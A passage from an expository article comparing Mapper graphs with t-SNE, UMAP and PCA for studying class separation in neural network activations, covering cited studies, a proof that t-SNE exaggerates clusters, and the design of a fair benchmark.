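| Which main settings does the user choose? | Lens, intervals, overlap, clustering method, ε and minPts | Perplexity | Number of neighbours and minimum distance |

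The last row favours the projections. Mapper has about six settings that can change the result, and its graphs are sensitive to several of them. t-SNE and UMAP also have technical settings, such as the number of optimisation steps, but *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving most of these at their defaults. This leaves researchers less room to tune a picture until the expected classes separate.

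UMAP also did well when McInnes and colleagues tested how much a layout changes if most of the data are missing. They used a million cell measurements and compared the layout of a random subset with the same points in the full layout. With only 5% of the data, UMAP's error per point was lower than any that t-SNE reached. This is evidence that UMAP's layouts are repeatable, but they can still distort the data.

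Speed is no longer much of a reason to choose between these methods. The original t-SNE compared every pair of points and became impractical beyond about 10,000 points. Modern versions handle tens of millions, according to de Bodt and colleagues. In 2018, UMAP took about 200 minutes to process three million word vectors with 300 coordinates each.

A less obvious difference is that a projection plots every activation, including unusual ones, whereas Mapper leaves out any that DBSCAN rejects as noise. Someone looking for odd photographs might therefore prefer a projection, although t-SNE shows outliers poorly for another reason.

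### Branches, loops and gradual change

Rathore and colleagues present branches and loops as structures that Mapper reveals but t-SNE and UMAP may not. The papers that introduced t-SNE and UMAP contain a fairly clear counterexample for loops. They use COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects, with each object photographed from 72 angles around a full turn. The photographs of one object should form a loop, because the last view is next to the first. In van der Maaten and Hinton's t-SNE map, many of the objects form closed loops. McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP kept more of the loops intact, including some intertwined ones.

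When an object looked much the same from the front and the back, t-SNE bent its loop so that the two views lay close together. It drew four toy cars as four parallel strips, because the cars resembled one another when seen from the same angle. In both cases the map reflects real similarities between the photographs, but a reader who didn't know about the turntable might not recognise the strips as rotations.

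COIL-20 is an easy case, however, because most of its loops are well apart. A fork between two classes in a layer is more like a continuous path that splits, which t-SNE and UMAP have more trouble showing. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from growing brain tissue, sampled over four months. The cells change gradually as they develop. PHATE and Laplacian eigenmaps showed this as a continuous path, but UMAP and especially t-SNE broke it into separate clusters.

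They saw something similar with the genotypes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. A child whose parents come from different continents should lie between two groups. UMAP and t-SNE may put the child inside one group instead, which makes the groups look more separate than they are.

The same could happen to an activation halfway between horse and deer. The map would show two separate groups, with a few deer among the horses, and the intermediate cases would no longer look intermediate. In a Mapper graph, such activations could form a mixed node with a branch on either side, provided there are enough of them to form a cluster. This is probably the best argument for using Mapper to study class separation, but it is based on how the methods work, and the one direct comparison on a convolutional network is weaker evidence than it first appears.

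### The leg and face fork

That comparison uses the fork between legs and faces in module 4c of InceptionV1, from a graph with 30% overlap and an ε of 1,330. The fork starts at a node of 381 activations whose three most common classes are rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. The link between these classes is visible in the photographs, which show both the legs and faces of rugby players and elephants, and human faces with the wigs. One branch continues with the legs of dogs and horses, and the other with people's faces.

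Rathore and colleagues projected all 300,000 activations with t-SNE and with UMAP. For t-SNE they used a perplexity of 50, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* had, and for UMAP they used 20 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.01. They then highlighted the activations from the fork. In both projections, these were scattered over the whole map, with no sign of two branches.

The projections may have lost a real structure, or both pictures may be correct and differ because the methods define closeness differently. Mapper links two activations if they lie in the same slice and within ε of each other. In t-SNE, a pair has much effect only if at least one of them is among the other's nearest few dozen points out of 300,000. In a dense region, thousands of pairs can meet Mapper's condition but not t-SNE's. t-SNE would then place each activation beside its closest neighbours,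 many of which have a slightly different norm and belong to other slices.

A bigger problem is that the test ran in only one direction. Rathore and colleagues chose a structure in the mapper graph and looked for it in the projections, but they didn't choose an island in the projections and look for it in the mapper graph. Almost any two ways of sorting the same things will fail a one-way test like this. If one deck of cards is sorted by suit and another by rank, the four aces lie together in the second deck and are scattered through the first, but that doesn't make sorting by suit a mistake. The thirteen hearts would give the opposite result.

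The PCA check on this fork is similarly unbalanced. A PCA of all 300,000 activations also showed no branches or clusters. The fork stood out only in a second PCA, of the roughly 86,000 activations (29%) inside the smallest box around it. t-SNE and UMAP should have been run on those activations too. Because they weren't, the test can't show that they are worse than PCA at finding the fork.

PCA misses structure in a whole layer because two components can show only two directions. If the averages of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were spread out evenly, as in neural collapse, they would vary equally in nine directions, and the first two components would contain 2/9, or 22%, of the variation between classes. Several classes would overlap in the plot even though none overlap in the layer. PCA can work very well for two classes on their own. In the twelve-point example it reproduces the two rays exactly,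 because the points already lie in a plane.

### Whether projections exaggerate clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, settled part of a long argument about these maps. They proved that the strength of a clustering cannot be inferred from a t-SNE map, even if the map looks perfect. The main step is short. Add the same constant C to every squared distance, and the neighbour probabilities become

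$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

because the factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ cancels. Nothing that t-SNE works with has changed, so the possible maps are the same. But if C is large, all the distances are now nearly equal and there is hardly any clustering left.

They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

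$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The silhouette score is near 1 when groups are well separated and near 0 when they are barely separated. In the twelve-point example, the horses and deer have an average silhouette of 0.40. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the range of distances from 1–6 to 10.0–11.7, and the silhouette falls to 0.05. t-SNE can't distinguish the altered data set from the original at any perplexity.

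Bergam and colleagues did the same with real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. They built an "impostor" data set with much weaker clusters, and t-SNE produced an essentially identical map. UMAP isn't exactly invariant to the constant, and the clusters moved on its map, but they looked just as distinct.

Mapper has the same weakness, at least if someone retunes it. In the twelve-point impostor, two points are neighbours at ε = 10.11 exactly when the corresponding points in the original data were neighbours at ε = 1.5. If the intervals are also adjusted to contain the same points, the graph has the same five nodes and the same clean branches. However, Mapper's ε is a distance in the original space, and researchers usually report it. A reader who knows that ε is 10.11 and that distances across the whole data set range from 10.0 to 11.7 can tell that the classes are barely apart, which they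 could not tell from the perplexity.

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this insensitivity can also be useful. Independent noise in hundreds of coordinates adds roughly the same constant to every squared distance, so a method that ignores that constant can find groups that the noise would otherwise hide.

Their second result is that when all distances in a data set are nearly equal, tiny changes can produce any map that t-SNE is able to produce. They took 200 points at equal distances, altered the squared distances by about 1%, and got very different maps. UMAP was also very unstable on these data.

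Adding a single point can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated easily, and added one point at the overall mean. The map no longer showed the two clusters. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points in the same cloud are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the cloud's centre, so the added point is the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. One such point affected UMAP less, although several could change the shape of its clusters.

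Weak activations could pull different classes together on a t-SNE map. A weak activation near the origin is about r away from any activation of norm r, while two activations of norm r that point more than 60° apart are further than r from each other. If activations of the same class are spread that widely, the weak ones could become common neighbours of activations from different classes. Counting how often each activation appears among the others' nearest neighbours would show whether this is a real problem. Mapper with a norm lens largely avoids it because weak and strong activations fall in different slices.

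The third result is a limit on how far t-SNE can place an outlier from the other points. Whatever the data, in a finished map of many points that distance can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the other points, and in practice it was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 card payments, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE could likewise hide a photograph that a network represents very unusually among the others.

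These results concern what a t-SNE map can't rule out, but earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues also discuss, show that t-SNE does separate groups that are round and far enough apart. t-SNE also never receives the class labels, so it can't make islands match them by accident. If each island contains a single class, near neighbours in that layer do tend to share a class, though the width of the gaps between islands may be misleading.

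The broader defence comes from de Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 researchers that includes McInnes. Their review appeared shortly before the proof and addresses older versions of the same complaint. They accept that neighbour-based maps can exaggerate separation and that distances between clusters are not meaningful, and they suggest removing the tick marks from the axes. They argue that a map is a tool for noticing things, and that anything it suggests needs a separate test. They have used their own maps to find retracted papers, duplicated samples and wrong labels.

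They also point out that clustering attracts less criticism than projection, although it too involves subjective choices and can distort the data even more by forcing everything into separate groups. That objection applies to Mapper because DBSCAN makes a hard decision within each slice about which activations belong together, though the overlap between slices lessens the problem.

When they introduced UMAP, McInnes and colleagues also warned that it can find structure in noise. They ran it on points spread evenly through a cube, with the number of neighbours set low, and the plot showed structure that wasn't in the data. They advise particular care with fewer than 500 points.

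### Projections of trained networks

Whatever their faults, projections have produced some evidence about class separation that the Mapper studies lack. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used t-SNE to compare a network before and after training. They also gave each map a score, the neighbourhood hit:

$$\mathrm{NH} = \frac1N\sum_{i}\frac{\#\{\text{map neighbours of } i \text{ with the same class as } i\}}{6}.$$

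The score is the average share of a dot's six nearest neighbours on the map that have the same class as the dot. With ten equally common classes, a random arrangement would score about 10%.

For 2,000 test images of handwritten digits, a map of the raw pixels scored 89.1%. A map of the last hidden layer of a network with four hidden layers and random weights scored 83.8%, so the untrained network preserved most of the class structure in the pixels. After 100 passes through the training data, the same layer showed much clearer separation. Some of the dots that still lay among another class were digits the network had misread, such as a 3 it had labelled as a 5.

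The untrained network and the test images make this a better design than a single picture of a trained network, but it doesn't follow classes through convolutional layers, because Rauber and colleagues used only the fully connected layers at the end of their convolutional networks. The score is also calculated from the t-SNE map, so it includes any distortion t-SNE introduced. Using the six nearest neighbours in the original space would avoid this and is no harder.

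A t-SNE map can make digits easier to look at, but a score computed from the map can overstate how well the original points separate. Van der Maaten and Hinton classified 6,000 digits by copying the label of the nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with only the two t-SNE coordinates, even though t-SNE was not given the labels.

A page from Utrecht University about the same project shows how the digits move during training. Each image leaves a trail that runs from dark to bright, and the trails fan out from an unstructured centre into separate classes. The picture closely resembles a mapper graph with a mixed core and single-class branches, but its centre is the start of training, while the centre of a mapper graph is the low-norm part of one layer at one moment.

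Activation atlases use projections on a larger scale. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses UMAP to arrange a million randomly sampled activations on a plane. It then lays a grid over the plane, averages the activations in each cell and generates an image to represent each average. In the InceptionV1 atlas, a cell's size shows how many activations it contains, and its label gives the class it supports most. Regions of the atlas show electronics, buildings, food or animal ears, so a whole layer is easier to take in at a glance than it would be in a graph of unlabelled circles.

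Rathore and colleagues object that an atlas averages activations after the projection. If UMAP has put two unrelated activations in the same cell, the average represents neither. The researchers' software also generates images from averages, but of clusters formed in the original space. This improves on the atlas but doesn't fully solve the problem. The mixed core of the twelve-point example contains H1, H2, D1 and D2, and their average lies between the two rays, where there are no points. An image generated from that average would show a horse–deer hybrid that might not match any photograph.

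### Using the methods together

The simplest way to combine Mapper with t-SNE and UMAP is to show both pictures on the screen. In the software of Rathore and colleagues, selecting a node of the mapper graph highlights its activations in the t-SNE and UMAP maps. Because 300,000 dots are hard to see and slow to draw, users can switch to samples of 5,000 to 100,000. If a branch's activations also form a compact island on the map, they are grouped together under two quite different definitions of closeness. A branch whose activations scatter across the map may still be real, but it needs more support. Selecting an island on the map and highlighting its nodes in the graph would complete the leg and face test.

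Mapper often uses PCA coordinates as its lens, but it could use the two coordinates of a t-SNE or UMAP map instead. Each slice would then be a rectangle of the map, and DBSCAN would cluster the activations in that rectangle by their distances in the original activation space. If the map has put two unrelated groups on top of each other, DBSCAN can separate them into two nodes. But if the map has split a continuous group in two and the gap is wider than the overlap between rectangles, no slice contains both sides, and the graph will be split in the same place.

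For class separation, the tearing matters more, because it creates the clean splits that researchers hope to find. A t-SNE lens would carry t-SNE's exaggerated gaps into the Mapper graph, where they would look like independent evidence. The L2 norm is a cruder lens, but it can't introduce these gaps.

The third combination applies Mapper first and then a projection, as in the local PCA of the leg and face fork. PCA suits this step because it gives a fixed formula for placing new points. A researcher could compute the two axes from the activations in a fork, then project activations from new images onto them. Checking whether new legs and faces land on the correct sides would test the fork on images that were not used to find it. Standard t-SNE has no such formula, so adding new images usually means computing a new map.

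De Bodt and colleagues advise against running a cluster analysis on a two-dimensional map, since the analysis would pick up the map's distortions, and suggest checking any pattern against the high-dimensional data. They see a need for ways to check clusters like this, as persistent homology can already do for loops. A Mapper graph with settings chosen in advance could be one of them.

### What a fair benchmark would need

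Two recent benchmarks each cover one side of the comparison. De Bodt and colleagues tested six projection methods, but not Mapper, on four data sets. They measured how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours remained its neighbours on the map, and how well distances on the map matched the original ones. t-SNE did best on the first measure, and PCA and a related distance-preserving method did best on the second. Sen and colleagues compared Mapper variants with each other.

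Mapper doesn't fit easily into the first kind of benchmark. An activation has no position of its own in a Mapper graph and may belong to two nodes, so there are no ten nearest neighbours to count. A fair benchmark would have to score the conclusions people draw from the pictures, such as whether and where two classes meet.

A benchmark for comparing the methods would need data for which the correct answers are known in advance. One could generate artificial activations in 512 dimensions, with realistic norms, and choose the angle between each pair of classes. Some data sets should contain a fork and others a continuous cloud without one, so that the benchmark measures false alarms as well as misses. Each method would need a fixed rule for choosing its settings without the labels, and the same number of attempts. Otherwise Mapper, which has more settings, would have more chances to succeed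 by luck.

The readers shouldn't know which data sets contain a fork. De Bodt and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred eye-catching maps, and clear separation between classes was part of what made a map eye-catching. A reader with that preference would do well on every data set with a fork and badly on all the others.

Nobody knows the right answer for real layers, but the Henze–Penrose statistic or a linear probe on new images could provide a standard that doesn't depend on Mapper, t-SNE or UMAP. A natural first test would use horses and deer in the last few layers of ResNet-18, with activations from an untrained copy of the network as one of the data sets in which no fork should appear.
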